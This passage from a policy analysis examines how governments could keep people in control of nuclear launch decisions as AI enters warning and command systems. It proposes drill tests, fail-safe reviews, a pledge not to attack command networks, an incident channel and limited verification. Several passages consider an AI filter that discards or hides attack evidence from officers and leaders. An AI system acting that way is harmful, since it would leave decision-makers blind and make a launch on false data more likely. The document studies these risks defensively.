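5. Named people are responsible for the trigger, the software and the final approval.

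An inspector could test the time condition in a drill with a stopwatch. If it takes 90 seconds to call a radar station and get an answer, an officer who has 30 seconds to decide does not control the result. Launch under attack might fail this test even without AI, because a president who waited for radar confirmation would have so little time left.

The inspector could test for independent evidence by feeding the software a false attack and seeing whether the officer has any way to discover the mistake. Two displays fed by the same processing centre would not count as independent evidence. If the system uses an AI filter, the inspector would also have to make the filter discard signs of a simulated attack and see whether the crews find them in the unfiltered data. That data is useful only if some officers still practise reading it.

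The inspector would have to find out whether crews use their power to refuse, since a manual can only show that they have it. A crew that wrongly approved one false alarm in ten would still have about a 5 percent chance of rejecting 29 planted false alarms in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). So 29 straight rejections would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the crew's error rate was below 10 percent. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take 299 straight rejections.

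A large force could run that many drills, although crews might behave differently if they guessed that an alarm was a test. The drills must also include realistic simulated attacks, because a crew that rejected every alarm would otherwise get a perfect score. Human control here depends on the power to reject a machine's finding. It does not require letting officers veto a president's lawful order, which would create a different problem of control.

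Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so a missile force can meet the recall condition only by waiting before launch. Winnefeld's delayed order meets this condition if a cancellation can reach the forces over a communication link the attacker has not cut.

Responsibility is hardest to establish when a rule stays in force after the person who approved it has left office. The president in the first case might have left office, and the successor might never have read the rule. Such rules would be safer if they expired when a new president took office, unless that president renewed them. A named official should approve the threshold at which the AI filter discards data. The French defence ministry's ethics committee has similarly recommended clear chains of responsibility for military AI in general, whatever the AI does.

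The software that launches under an old rule fails most of these conditions. The president had plenty of time beforehand to consider hypothetical attacks, but nobody considers the real one or can reject the evidence for it. The officer with 30 seconds could meet the conditions if a second sensor's reading were already available and a refusal stopped the warning from going forward as verified. The AI filter could meet them if officers had the unfiltered data and enough time to use it. Whether a system uses AI therefore does not by itself determine whether it meets the conditions.

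Governments have already discussed some of these requirements for conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report, summarised by Su and colleagues, operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to limit its targets and where and how long it operates, and to interrupt it or switch it off. This list covers recall well but is less suited to nuclear warning, where the officer cannot see the missile and the information may be false. The United States prefers to speak of human judgement over conventional weapons, and Russia rejects any discussion of the forms and degrees of human involvement, so neither is likely to accept detailed conditions soon.

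### Reviews a government can run by itself

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A government can test its own systems without such an agreement, and two American proposals describe how it might do so.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' framework, the Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would measure how often an AI system produced confident but false output under realistic conditions. They would also simulate attacks on the AI to see how it and its operators behaved. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal, so that the council would consider AI risks alongside decisions about new equipment.

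The simulated attacks are the most valuable part, because they would show whether crews could catch false data with their usual equipment and deadlines. The framework sets no pass mark, so a poor result would not automatically stop a system from entering service. STRATCOM would also be assessing systems it wants to use.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative favours fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in 2022. Isabelle Williams, writing for the Initiative, warns that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Su and colleagues also want future reviews to examine technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

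These reviews have the advantage of breadth as well as independence. The Federation's framework covers NC3 and the maintenance of the warhead stockpile, while Williams is also concerned about AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. Suppose an AI filter in an ordinary intelligence agency discards a report that would have explained an adversary's missile movements. That mistake could affect what a president believes, but a review limited to NC3 would not examine the filter.

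A state can carry out a fail-safe review without trusting its rivals or telling them what it found, so the review is politically easy but does little to reassure anyone else. The UN resolution calls for states to report their safeguards voluntarily, without prejudice to national security. A government could publish the conditions it applies and the date of its last review while keeping the weaknesses secret.

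### A pledge to leave command systems alone

Human control over a state's own responses does not stop another state from corrupting the evidence that people rely on. Sisson and Kahl both propose limits on using AI against a rival's NC3. A broader pledge would rule out attacking those systems by any means.

The broader pledge, which is defined by effects and would forbid stopping a service or altering its data by any method, is easier to apply in one respect. Officers whose warning data disappeared could not tell whether an AI agent or a human hacker was responsible, so they could not know whether a pledge about AI had been broken. But they could see that a service had stopped, or later find that someone had altered their data.

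Spying is harder to include because neither side is likely to give it up. If the pledge allows spying, a state that finds an intruder will still not know what the intruder intends. If the pledge forbids it, both sides will probably cheat, and a discovered breach could look like the first move in a war. A workable version might allow spying but require intruders to withdraw on request, a duty that Perkovich and colleagues discussed.

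The two sides would also have to agree on which systems to protect. A full list would show the other side what to target, although early-warning satellites and large radars are no secret and could be named safely. Entanglement makes the choice harder, because a pledge limited to purely nuclear systems would be easier to keep but would leave out those shared with conventional forces, where a misunderstanding is most likely.

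A pledge between two nuclear powers would not bind their allies. Su and colleagues suggest that Japan, if it doubted American protection, might seek ways to disrupt an adversary's nuclear radars and communications. The 2024 drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars, which worried Washington, show the problem. A pledge would be more useful if each side also promised not to help an ally attack the covered systems.

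Even an imperfect pledge not to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could reduce the pressure to separate weapons from the chain of command. Teams in the 580-player wargame turned to pre-delegation and automation after learning that an enemy could disable their NC3. A pledge would not remove that ability, so it would reassure a government only if the side that broke it would lose something, such as similar protection for its own systems.

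### A channel for suspected incidents

Su and colleagues point to the Cold War agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989) as models. Both dealt with how American and Soviet forces behaved near each other and did not limit what weapons they owned. The 1989 agreement also covered interference with command and control networks that could hurt the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. A modern version could set out what each side must do when a warning or command system fails for no clear reason.

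Asking for an explanation is risky because a state that asks whether its rival has blinded a satellite reveals that it has lost the satellite's coverage. It could reduce this risk by also reporting minor and ordinary faults, so that a call would not necessarily mean a serious loss. It could also describe the problem in general terms, such as reduced warning coverage, without naming the sensor. The channel for these calls would have to use equipment separate from the damaged network, where an attacker might forge messages.

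A denial alone is weak evidence because a guilty state would also deny responsibility. Visible action is more convincing. In the earlier invented example, two independent alarms left a 45 percent chance that the named state had attacked in preparation for a strike. Suppose that state denies it and brings its bombers back to base. If an innocent state would do this 90 percent of the time and a state preparing a strike 30 percent of the time, the new probability is:

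0.45 × 0.3 ÷ (0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.9) ≈ 21 percent

If a state preparing a strike would issue a denial as often as one that is not, a denial alone would leave the probability of a strike at 45 percent. The agreement should therefore list steps that a state can take quickly and its rival can observe, such as cancelling an exercise or returning aircraft to base. A state preparing a strike might still take these steps to deceive its rival, so the probability falls but does not reach zero.

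The channel could also protect both sides from a third party that wanted them to fight. An innocent state could use it to share technical evidence of who was behind the intrusion. That state might hesitate because the evidence could reveal how it spies on others, and the recipient might suspect a forgery. Specialists on both sides could agree in peacetime on which kinds of evidence they would accept.

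### What outsiders could verify

Inspectors can't verify software by counting it, as they can with missiles. They might watch two officers turn their keys and still not know whether a program could send the same launch signal without them. A state is equally reluctant to show its code whether it wants to prove that it has automated its weapons or that it hasn't, and programmers could replace the code after the inspectors left.

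No international body has the task of solving this. The UN has set up a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. Its suggested topics, listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), include warheads, nuclear material, facilities and delivery vehicles, but not command systems or software. The list is indicative, so the experts could add them.

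States could offer partial checks, such as inviting observers to exercises in which crews reject a planted false alarm, or showing them a physical switch that a person must close before a launch signal can pass. Each would show that a safeguard exists, but not that every launch must go through it. States would learn more from joint drills of an incident channel, which would show each side how fast the other answers and whether anyone with authority responds.

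Verification matters less for a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons than for a promise not to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state that secretly automated its nuclear forces would gain little extra deterrence, because a machine cannot deter an adversary that does not know about it. The state might still want the machine to guarantee retaliation, and the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret for years. But a state that secretly broke a pledge not to attack NC3 could gain a decisive advantage at the start of a war. Governments can reasonably accept a promise of human control with weak verification, but they should not drop their own defences because a rival has promised not to attack their networks.

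### States that fear decapitation

Russia, North Korea and Pakistan could object that a country with submarines at sea and many ways to communicate with them can easily promise human control. A state with few missiles and vulnerable leaders might think the same promise would make it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing those leaders. Pakistan made a milder version of this point when it abstained on the UN resolution, which it thought overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

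The objection is strong against a rule that only the head of state may ever decide, but weaker against the five conditions, because a surviving officer could meet them. For example, a general in a remote command post might have authority to retaliate if the leadership is dead, but only after instruments have registered nuclear explosions and the general has spent several hours trying other ways to reach the capital. The authority would lapse if anyone entitled to command answered. The general would have time, independent evidence and the power to refuse, and the government would know who was responsible. People would therefore control the decision, although this would not solve every problem of pre-delegation.

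A leader might still prefer a machine, because a general can die, refuse to launch or stage a coup. Naming several officers in different places would guard against the death of any one of them and make it less likely that all would refuse, but it would also give more people the means to launch without authorization. A leader who fears the army more than a foreign attack may find that unacceptable and is unlikely to accept a requirement for human control, however it is worded.

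Waiting also requires weapons that survive the first strike. A general does not have several hours to wait if an enemy could destroy the state's small force within minutes, which puts a poorer state at a disadvantage. Rivals could help by pledging not to attack the state's command systems, but the state would have to believe them.

Fear of decapitation does not justify the other two cases. Giving an officer only 30 seconds to confirm a warning does not make the leadership harder to kill, and neither does using an AI that hides evidence from leaders. Both make a launch on false data more likely, which is especially dangerous for a small nuclear state because its enemy's reply could destroy it. Such a state could keep its retaliation arrangements secret and still adopt the conditions on time and independent evidence for its warning crews.
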